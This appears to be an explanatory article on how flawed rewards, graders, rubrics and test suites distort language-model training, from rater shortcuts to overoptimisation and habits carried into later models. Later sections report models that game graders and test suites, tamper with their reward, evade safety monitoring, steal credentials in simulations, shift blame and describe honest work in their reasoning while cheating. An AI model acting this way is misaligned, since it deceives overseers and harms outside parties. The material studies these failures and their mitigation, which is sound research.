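In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize online posts and news articles, using raters who picked the best of four summaries. The model became what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people in 96% of comparisons on posts and 84% on news.

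Part of this preference was reasonable. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copier had made no unsupported claims in 26 of the post summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters would prefer copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were mainly checking for copying, since that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated.

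When choosing the best of four summaries of posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the hired raters only 46% of the time; guessing would give 25%. The gap gave some warning of a problem, but because the researchers often disagreed among themselves, it was hard to tell whether the gap came from sloppy work or from a shortcut the raters shared.

### Hidden context

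A fitted score can also go wrong even when every rater judges carefully. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, an unrecorded circumstance, or the question raters were told to answer.

Suppose raters rank three replies to a question about mixing household chemicals. A explains everything, B explains part of it with a warning, and C refuses. Sixty percent of the raters rank the replies A, B, C because they want an informative answer. The other 40% rank them B, C, A because they consider the full explanation dangerous. The dataset doesn't record which group each rater belongs to.

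If every pair comes up equally often, A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2 average wins. B beats A 40% of the time but beats C every time, for a total of 1.4. C gets 0.4. A reward model that fits this data as well as the Bradley-Terry formula allows will put B first:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
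| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A. It gives each reply only one score, and no set of three scores can match all three percentages. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its recorded win rates. The predicted rates total 1.2 for A (0.42 + 0.78) and 1.4 for B (0.58 + 0.82). A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so B must score higher than A.

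Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and scores that can take any value. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, so in practice the ranking only tends to follow the Borda count. The result also explains why random label flips spread evenly across the data don't change the order, because they move every win rate toward one half by the same proportion.

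Putting B first may be sensible, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But nobody chose this voting rule, which came with the formula. If the developers had left C out of their data, A would have come first, so the ranking of two replies can depend on whether someone also sampled a third. The rule also rewards lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A, their favorite, would win.

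The fitted score also doesn't reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content. As an invented example, suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%. The average student gains 1.2 from seeing it, but 80% of comparisons go against showing it, so the policy learns to leave it out.

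Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. They also show that the ordinary method does recover it under certain conditions, mainly that the hidden context disturbs every option in the same random way. That condition fails when one group has a special stake in one kind of answer, as the low-income students do.

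### Helpful and harmless labels in one reward model

Anthropic's public dataset has hidden context by design, because it includes both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion behind each label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels, and one on both. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful response, each paired with one safe response and one harmful one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy, while the combined model reached 68.2%. Because a harmful answer is often very helpful to the person asking,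 a combined reward model would reward a successful jailbreak about a quarter of the time even with no wrong labels.

They also trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A reply that is helpful but harmful, or harmless but unhelpful, should get a wide range. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text could explain. In one version, it explained 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed the hidden question even though the model had no information about it. A second version also showed a drop, but its figure for harmlessness alone was 53%, the same as the first version's figure for the combined labels, so no single threshold marks a dataset as mixed.

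Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range penalizes replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The best version of this method cut the share of jailbreaks that the combined model preferred from 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova examined the same conflict across 54 reward models. They trained small language models from two families, in three sizes each and from three random starting points, on helpful, harmless or mixed data. On test items that at least one of the single-purpose models got right, the mixed models were also right 57% of the time on average for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. The mixed models were best at keeping simple behavior, such as preferring a good ordinary answer or refusing an offensive request,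 but often lost harder distinctions.

Some of that loss probably comes from guessing. On the test labeled "Chat", all three kinds of model were right only about half the time, and a model that guesses will often miss items that another model guessed correctly. The results are clearer on a set of items that pairs a correct reply with one that looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. The harmless models chose correctly 65% of the time and the helpful models 23%. The mixed models had picked up the helpful models' weakness and chose correctly 22% of the time.

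Tanwar and Atanasova take the harmless models' success as a sign that harmlessness training protects against deceptive replies. The success could also come from the models scoring whichever reply looks more helpful lower, which leads to the correct choice when that reply is the wrong one. They seem to do this, since they chose correctly only 16% of the time on a standard test of helpfulness, far below chance.

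Mixed models' scores also clustered closer to zero than those of single-purpose models, even when the mixed models chose correctly. Like random flips, contradictory labels would have this effect because opposing labels partly cancel each other out.

To locate the conflict inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. Nearly half of the helpfulness and harmlessness neurons were the same. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpful model into a mixed one shifted the mixed model in one direction, and copying it from a harmless model shifted it in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the two objectives compete for the same parts of a small network. A larger network may have room to keep them apart, but the study doesn't test that.

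### Errors where there are no labels

A reward model also scores replies unlike any that raters have judged, and correct labels don't guarantee sensible scores for those replies. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) looked at reward models whose training had covered some kinds of harm but not others. One gave a high score, 3.91, to a reply about how to dump toxic chemicals without anyone noticing, probably because its training had not covered environmental damage. It gave −3.69 to a reply that told a military recruiter to make sure people understood the dangers and consented. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the scores don't show how common it is.

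The effects of misspecified labels can also spread beyond the subject they cover. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on just 1,000 pairs of replies about either medicine or finance, with harmful advice labeled as better. These models also preferred harmful replies to general questions. The researchers trained other reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies gave sound advice and the politer one was labeled as better. Those models developed no general preference for harmful replies, so the content of the labels caused the shift rather than the extra training. Ordinary language models trained on the same harmful pairs shifted much less. A developer who finds bad labels in one narrow part of a dataset therefore can't assume that they affect only that subject.

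Reward models can fail even on familiar subjects if they rely on the wrong features. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, gave reward models two similar questions with different answers. For example, the primary colors for mixing paint or ink are cyan, magenta and yellow, while those for mixing light are red, green and blue. A sound reward model should score each answer higher when it follows its own question than when it follows the other.

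The reward models, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, matched the right answer to a question 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A majority vote among three of the researchers was right 82.8% of the time. The reward models had apparently learned what a good answer looks like but not how to check it against the question.

Shen and colleagues then trained one reward model on extra examples of this kind and used it to train a policy. Human raters scored that policy's answers at 57.8% for usefulness, against 50.9% for a policy trained with the standard reward model. Relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, which is the usual test, had risen by only one point, from 75.6% to 76.6%. These models are several generations old, so the near-chance scores are out of date, but the comparison is still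 one of the few that follow a specific flaw from a reward model into the policy.

### Tests that accept wrong answers and reject right ones

In mathematics and programming, developers often do not need a preference model. For code, they can use a *test suite*, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The label "correct" then means "passed the tests".

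Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and every test uses a list with an odd number of entries. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will pass, even though it can return the wrong answer when the number of entries is even. This is a *false acceptance*. If a correct program prints "3.0" where the tests expect "3", it fails, which is a *false rejection*. Both errors occur because the tests don't match the intended objective, which is to find the median.

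False acceptances matter most on hard tasks. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, α the chance that the tests accept a wrong attempt, and β the chance that they reject a right one. Among the attempts that pass, the share that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the tests pass 5% of incorrect attempts and fail 5% of correct ones, so that α and β are both 5%. If half of all attempts are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. That figure falls to 68% if one attempt in ten is correct, and to 16% if one in a hundred is. On the hardest tasks, where correct attempts are rare, most of the attempts that the tests reward would therefore be wrong.

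A test suite's errors are systematic, though averages like these can make it look like a slightly careless rater. A suite with no even-length list among its inputs will accept the same faulty program every time, whereas a careless rater might catch the fault on a second look. The reward is therefore misspecified consistently, which RL can exploit.

Many tasks are only partly checkable. An exact test can check the final number that a model reads off a chart, but not whether the model described the chart sensibly. Developers can write a rubric for such tasks and have a model judge apply it, but this brings back the uncertainty about how a rater reads a criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's mistakes add only noise when developers are scoring a fixed set of answers, whereas any consistent mistake becomes an incentive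 during RL.

One system that trains models to answer questions about images limits the role of the model judge. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a model only copies the value out of the answer, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. A model judge decides the remaining criteria.

Yu and colleagues also withhold information from these models. The model that copies out a value doesn't receive the correct one, because it might report that instead of what the answer contains. They keep the image from the judge, which might otherwise solve the problem itself and give credit for something the answer never stated. Both precautions are meant to reduce false acceptance, and they did so in the researchers' checks on failed answers.

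Adding up the scores for each criterion can introduce its own error. Suppose reading the clock correctly is worth half of the marks and five minor criteria share the rest. An answer that gives the wrong time but meets all five minor criteria gets 50%, although it has failed the task. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever an answer fails an essential criterion.

Across 15 benchmarks, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained only with exact checks of the final answer. For both methods, the researchers reported the version that scored highest on those same benchmarks, so all of the scores are probably slightly too high. Their trained grader scored individual criteria with 95% accuracy, measured against a consensus of stronger models rather than people. At that accuracy, it would mark every criterion in a ten-item rubric correctly only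 about 60% of the time if its errors were independent.

### Rubric changes that a benchmark doesn't reveal

Developers often revise the rubric that a model judge applies, then check the judge against human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a revised rubric can leave the judge's benchmark score intact while causing large shifts in its preferences on other kinds of prompts.

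In the worst case for harmlessness, the judge's agreement with human labels rose slightly on the benchmark, from 69% to 71%, but fell from 83% to 55% on the other prompts. The largest drop for helpfulness was from 62% to 52%, again with a steady benchmark score. The rubrics also shifted the preferences of other judge models. A majority vote of three judges recovered less than four percentage points of the lost accuracy at best, as expected when all three were given the same misleading rubric.

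The shift affected the policies that Ding and colleagues trained on the judge's labels. They compared each policy trained with the changed rubric to one trained with the original, and had a separate model pick the better response. On the affected kinds of prompts, the changed-rubric policy won only 40% of comparisons for helpfulness and 42% for harmlessness. Policies trained and tested on the benchmark's own prompts also did worse, winning 43% and 34%. A judge can match people's choices on a fixed set of comparisons and still label the new responses used in training differently.

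Ding and colleagues looked for rubrics with this effect, so their largest drops show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Their results still establish that an acceptable benchmark score does little to constrain a judge's preferences outside the benchmark.

### A correct label with its sign reversed

Even a sound label has to pass through code, and the plainest failure there is a wrong sign. It happened to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, when they were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone. Their reward had two parts:

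$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The reward model produced the score *r*. The other term penalized the policy π for writing text that was unlikely under the original language model ρ, which kept the writing natural. The coefficient β set the penalty's strength.

A bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, which people notice quickly. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training kept the policy's output in natural language while optimizing it for the lowest human ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening of the story was innocent.

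In the formula for random flips, this is the case where ε equals 1. The raters had judged the text correctly, and the reward model had learned from them which text was worst. Noisier labels would have given the policy a vaguer target. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it ended. They later suggested letting any rater who saw such text stop the training, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to halt the production line.

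## How training turns a reward error into behaviour

A reversed reward sign affects every output, which is why it ruined Ziegler and colleagues' policy overnight. Most reward errors are small and affect only some outputs. Whether the effect of such an error stays small depends on how strongly training optimises the reward, how often the starting model already shows the overrated behaviour, and which other outputs receive equally high rewards.

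### Small errors under strong optimisation

Developers still use rewards like that of Ziegler and colleagues, a score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model, π the policy and *r(y)* the score of an output *y*. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the net reward of one output. It shrinks as the policy produces that output more often than the starting model did. If one output had a higher net reward than another, the policy could gain by shifting a little probability toward it. At the optimum no such shift helps, so every output has the same net reward. Setting the brackets equal to a constant and solving for π gives

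$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every score therefore does not change the probabilities. If one kind of output scores δ higher than all the others, its odds grow by a factor of e^(δ/β).

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model gives these answers 0.3 points too many. Apart from this error, all answers score equally. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 99, or about 0.01. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e³, about 20, so 17% of answers become flattering. Halving β to 0.05 squares that factor and raises the share to 80%.

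| Penalty strength β | Growth in the odds | Share of flattering answers | Average excess reward per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 1% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 20 times | 17% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 403 times | 80% | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million times | over 99.9% | 0.30 |

An error like this is easy to overlook, as the last column shows. Someone who checks a sample of the starting model's answers will find an average error of 0.003 points. The reward model stays the same during training, but at β = 0.05 the average error grows eightyfold because the policy now mostly produces the answers that the reward model gets wrong.

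Even a behavior that is rare before training can become common. Flattery that starts in 1% of answers reaches half of them when δ/β is 4.6. If it starts in 0.01% of answers, a hundred times fewer, δ/β only has to double, to 9.2.

The formula describes where training would end up, but real runs stop earlier and can reward only what the policy produces. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the course of training as a kind of natural selection between ways of answering. In such models, how fast a behavior spreads depends on its current share of outputs and on how far its reward exceeds the average. A behavior that appears in a millionth of outputs may never turn up during a run. Some developers set β to zero, which leaves only the length of the run and the range of outputs the policy samples to limit how far the policy moves.

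### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, in place of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. At first, a policy's scores from both models rose. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. Early in training, the policy can raise its score by writing better answers. Once those improvements become harder to find, more of the remaining gains come from answers that the reward model overrates.

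Errors in the automatic graders that developers now use for mathematics and logic also affect what models learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers rewarded a small model with scores from a second model that had learned to judge reasoning steps, and the small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. In another, the grader was an exact program. The models were supposed to find the rule behind a set of examples, but the program checked only how they classified the examples, so they learned to list each example's classification instead. The reward and the true performance diverged from about step 250.

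### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiments on which errors spread, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer perfectly, and built specific faults into the checker.

One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and mostly kept doing the sums properly. Its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker, because wrong answers received the same reward as right ones. Another checker accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6% because using that word led the policy to write a short program it could not run and make up the result.

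A checker that accepted near misses also produced a plateau. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so when all of them pass, none is reinforced.

The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from a fault that had affected very few answers at first. The outcome depended on how often the starting model used the trigger and how much better answers containing it scored than the others in their group. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

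Unplanned faults can have the same effect, as Gupta and Joshi's review shows. One model judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase about reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. The outcome can also depend on chance. When researchers trained a policy against another judge from ten random starting points, five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A developer who had tried only one run could have concluded that the judge was sound.

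False rejections do less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. When the checker rejected a common way of formatting formulas, the policy dropped the format, and its accuracy caught up later. False rejections still do harm when training time is short, or when the checker rejects every answer in some subject, since the policy then gets no reward for learning that subject.

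### Errors that training tolerates

The policy cannot learn to exploit a random error, because no feature of the output predicts it. At moderate rates, random error only shrinks the reward gap between right and wrong answers, as it does with preference labels. The gap in average reward falls from one point to *J*, which is one minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections.

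In the formula for the optimum, shrinking the gap to *J* strengthens the penalty as much as dividing β by *J* would. If the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.2, the optimal policy under a correct grader solves it 94% of the time. If one verdict in five flips at random, *J* is 0.6 and the optimal policy solves it only 69% of the time. With no penalty, the policy moves toward the correct answer in both cases, but more slowly when the grader is noisy. *Rate or Fate?* calls this "rate, not fate". At *J* = 0, the grader is no better than chance and the policy learns nothing from it. When *J* is negative, the policy moves toward wrong answers.

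Several experiments found that training can tolerate some reward errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in programming. When up to 15% of whole groups of attempts had their rewards reversed, the best results stayed within two points of those from a run with correct rewards, but reversing the rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered results by three to five points.

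Training tolerated noise less well in other experiments. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although *J* was still 0.4. In a study that used a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 31 points, depending on the model. The formula predicts some loss under a penalty, but not such a wide range. At the same *J*, false acceptances also did more damage than false rejections. Training therefore tolerates noise for some models under some settings, and a developer would have to test whether it does for the model in question.

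Gupta and Joshi point out that *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a different kind of error from the optimistic papers it seems to contradict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* draws its errors afresh each time a question comes up, and it states that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive* uses wrong answer keys, many of them taken from a model's own mistakes. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and the policy already tends to give that answer. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Even the larger drop may understate the harm from bad keys, because 16% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. A mathematical correction for noisy rewards failed on these labels even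 when the researchers supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

If rewards carry no information, *J* is zero and the optimum is the starting model. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards and saw its accuracy on MATH-500 rise by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers also helped. The same faulty rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

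Since the rewards contained no information about mathematics, the improvement must have come from the model or the training algorithm. Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so if it is 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model usually does. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style like computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

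*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that training on random rewards might only have made the Qwen model better at recalling answers, since it had evidently seen many of the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, its rate was zero.

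Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the format of the test, because the chat format had made its starting score too low.

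*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same split between model families. A newer Qwen model improved when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not, although the Qwen model showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math. However, Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who found gains outside the Qwen family, calculated that clipping is too weak to explain them, and attributed them to the strength of the starting model.

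There is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test problems, but this doesn't rule out clipping, which could be what brings out the memorised answers. The new arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in kind, because their long decimal calculations leave little room for a helpful style of reasoning. Under each explanation, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the labels were right.

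### A direct comparison of weak and strong tests

Random rewards are an extreme case of reward error. A test suite that accepts some wrong programs is a more ordinary one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for such suites and called for an experiment that would train models on the same tasks with faulty and repaired tests. Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

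Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained each copy for 400 steps from five random starting points, then scored both on 292 other tasks using the newer kind of tests.

The copy trained on the stronger tests led by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to accept any gap below 1.5 points. Yet the copy trained on the weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward during training. Nearly half of the extra passes Zhang examined rewarded incorrect code. In most of the others, the newer tests were faulty or the program had broken a convention the task never stated.

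Persistent errors in one direction did no more damage than that, and the natural-selection picture suggests why. Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. Zhang used no penalty, but the formula for the penalised optimum leads to the same conclusion. If the model writes four correct programs for every wrong one that is rewarded by mistake, training makes both more common at the expense of programs that fail, and the ratio stays at four to one. Zhang's data fit this, since wrong programs made up a steady share of the rewarded attempts from the first steps onward, and the untrained model was already making the same kinds of mistake. The share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

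The mistakes also varied too much for the model to learn a habit from them. On the task that gave wrong programs the most reward, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

These were small models on short exercises, and none of them had found a way to interfere with the tests. Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. The weak tests may also have done damage on particular kinds of task, which the average could hide. On new tasks of the kind that the weak tests grade badly, the copy trained on stronger tests scored 1.6 points higher. But in a second model family the difference was 1.4 points in the other direction, so this remains unsettled.

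The outlook is worse on hard tasks, where most passing attempts may be wrong. Strong optimisation moves nearly all the probability to passing attempts without changing their relative proportions. If 1% of attempts initially use a trick that passes any test and only 0.1% are correct, about 91% of attempts will use the trick after training. The trick also works on every task, so thousands of tasks reinforce the same behaviour, whereas each of Zhang's wrong programs passed the tests for a single exercise.

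### When exploiting the grader becomes a habit

A model that learns such a trick may change in other ways too. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models that had learned to exploit the graders of coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private.

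Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their coding tasks had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, they described the weaknesses in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model had earlier been trained on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned them.

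When the instructions described the weaknesses, all four models learned to exploit them at most settings of β, which ranged from 0 to 0.02. By the formula, penalties this small do almost nothing to discourage exploitation. If passing earns one point more than failing, β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of passing by e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number, though this is only a rough guide because the algorithm rescales rewards. The researchers got consistent exploitation only after they moved to harder problems and kept those on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5%, as one would expect if models learn the trick more readily when honest solutions are scarce.

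The wider misbehavior occurred, but inconsistently. One model shifted blame onto a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but gave bad answers in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three others. When the researchers accidentally combined both versions of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned than its comparison models. A penalty also caused some models to describe honest work in their written reasoning while they continued to exploit the tests.

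Anthropic ran a larger experiment in August 2026. It trained a model in the size class of its Opus line with large-scale RL on 80 of its own production environments, all of which the company knew to be exploitable. The researchers wanted to approximate a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

When a task had a visible grader, the model would go to great lengths to satisfy it, and its reasoning showed a strong focus on getting a high score. In simulated security exercises, it left its permitted area, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did so after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, give dangerous biological advice when a grader rewarded it, and evade safety monitoring to cheat.

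Without a clear grader or a way to earn reward by misbehaving, the same model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. The grader's approval had apparently become the goal of the task. The reference failure carried through to behaviour because the developers used the score to stand for good work and the model pursued the score.

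Anthropic's starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. The training therefore caused the change, but this comparison can't separate the effect of reward hacking from that of so much additional RL. A better control would be the same model after equally long training in repaired environments. Golechha and colleagues trained controls with the weaknesses removed, and one of them still drifted slightly toward misalignment.

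Anthropic also selected environments for their weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how much exploitation an ordinary run would contain or how much is needed to produce this behavior. The attacks took place in simulations, some of which copied real incidents from 2026, including one that Hugging Face and OpenAI had reported. Reproducing an incident with a model trained to hack is weak evidence about why a different company's model behaved that way. Anthropic concludes only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

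### Inoculation prompting

Developers rarely find and repair every weakness in their training environments. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a way to limit the consequences of those that remain. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that permits the behavior they expect the grader to reward by mistake. For a coding task, developers might tell the model that the only aim is to make the tests pass and that any method is acceptable.

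The model still learns to exploit the tests, but in experiments, presenting this as acceptable largely prevented the misbehavior from spreading to other situations.

The likely explanation is that permission changes what the reward reinforces. A model that has no permission to exploit the tests has to go against its developers' wishes to earn the reward, so training may strengthen a general readiness to act against their wishes. If the model has permission, it is following instructions when it takes the same actions, so rewarding them is less likely to strengthen that readiness.

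Inoculation prompting leaves the misspecified label unchanged and changes the instructions to match what the label rewards. The policy still gets credit for work it hasn't done, and may not learn the skill the task was supposed to teach. The developers also have to anticipate the error well enough to describe it. Permission to pass tests by any means covers many programming tricks, including some that nobody has found yet. But inoculation prompting would not help with a reward model that slightly overrates flattery unless someone had already noticed the error. The Hacker-Opus researchers therefore recommend it as a backstop, alongside deliberately trying to break the environments before training and monitoring the model during training.

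## How errors carry over into later datasets and models

An error in a reward can persist even if developers fix the reward before their next training run, because that run may start from a model trained with the bad reward or use text that such a model wrote. The error can also reach new data less directly, for instance when an example keeps the score it was given, or when someone reuses a label that other people made for another purpose.

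### The goblin case

The most detailed public account of an error passing from one model to the next is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users complained in November 2025 that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

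The first real clue came with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option used a prompt to make it act as a playful, wise mentor who never takes a subject too solemnly. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations that didn't use Nerdy.

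OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had asked for creatures, but the developers used the reward as a proxy for a playful style, and a goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

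This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the tic spread from the Nerdy training and that a feedback loop then strengthened it. In this loop, the reward makes the tic more common in rollouts, developers use some of those rollouts as SFT examples, and the next model learns the tic by imitation.

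GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding tool.

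OpenAI measured something at each step, but inferred the connections between the steps:

| Step | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward to the habit | Higher scores for creature outputs in 76.2% of audited datasets | The reward made the habit grow under the Nerdy prompt |
| From Nerdy to other conversations | Mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt | The habit transferred from Nerdy training |
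| From one model to the next | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Reused rollouts helped to spread and reinforce the habit |

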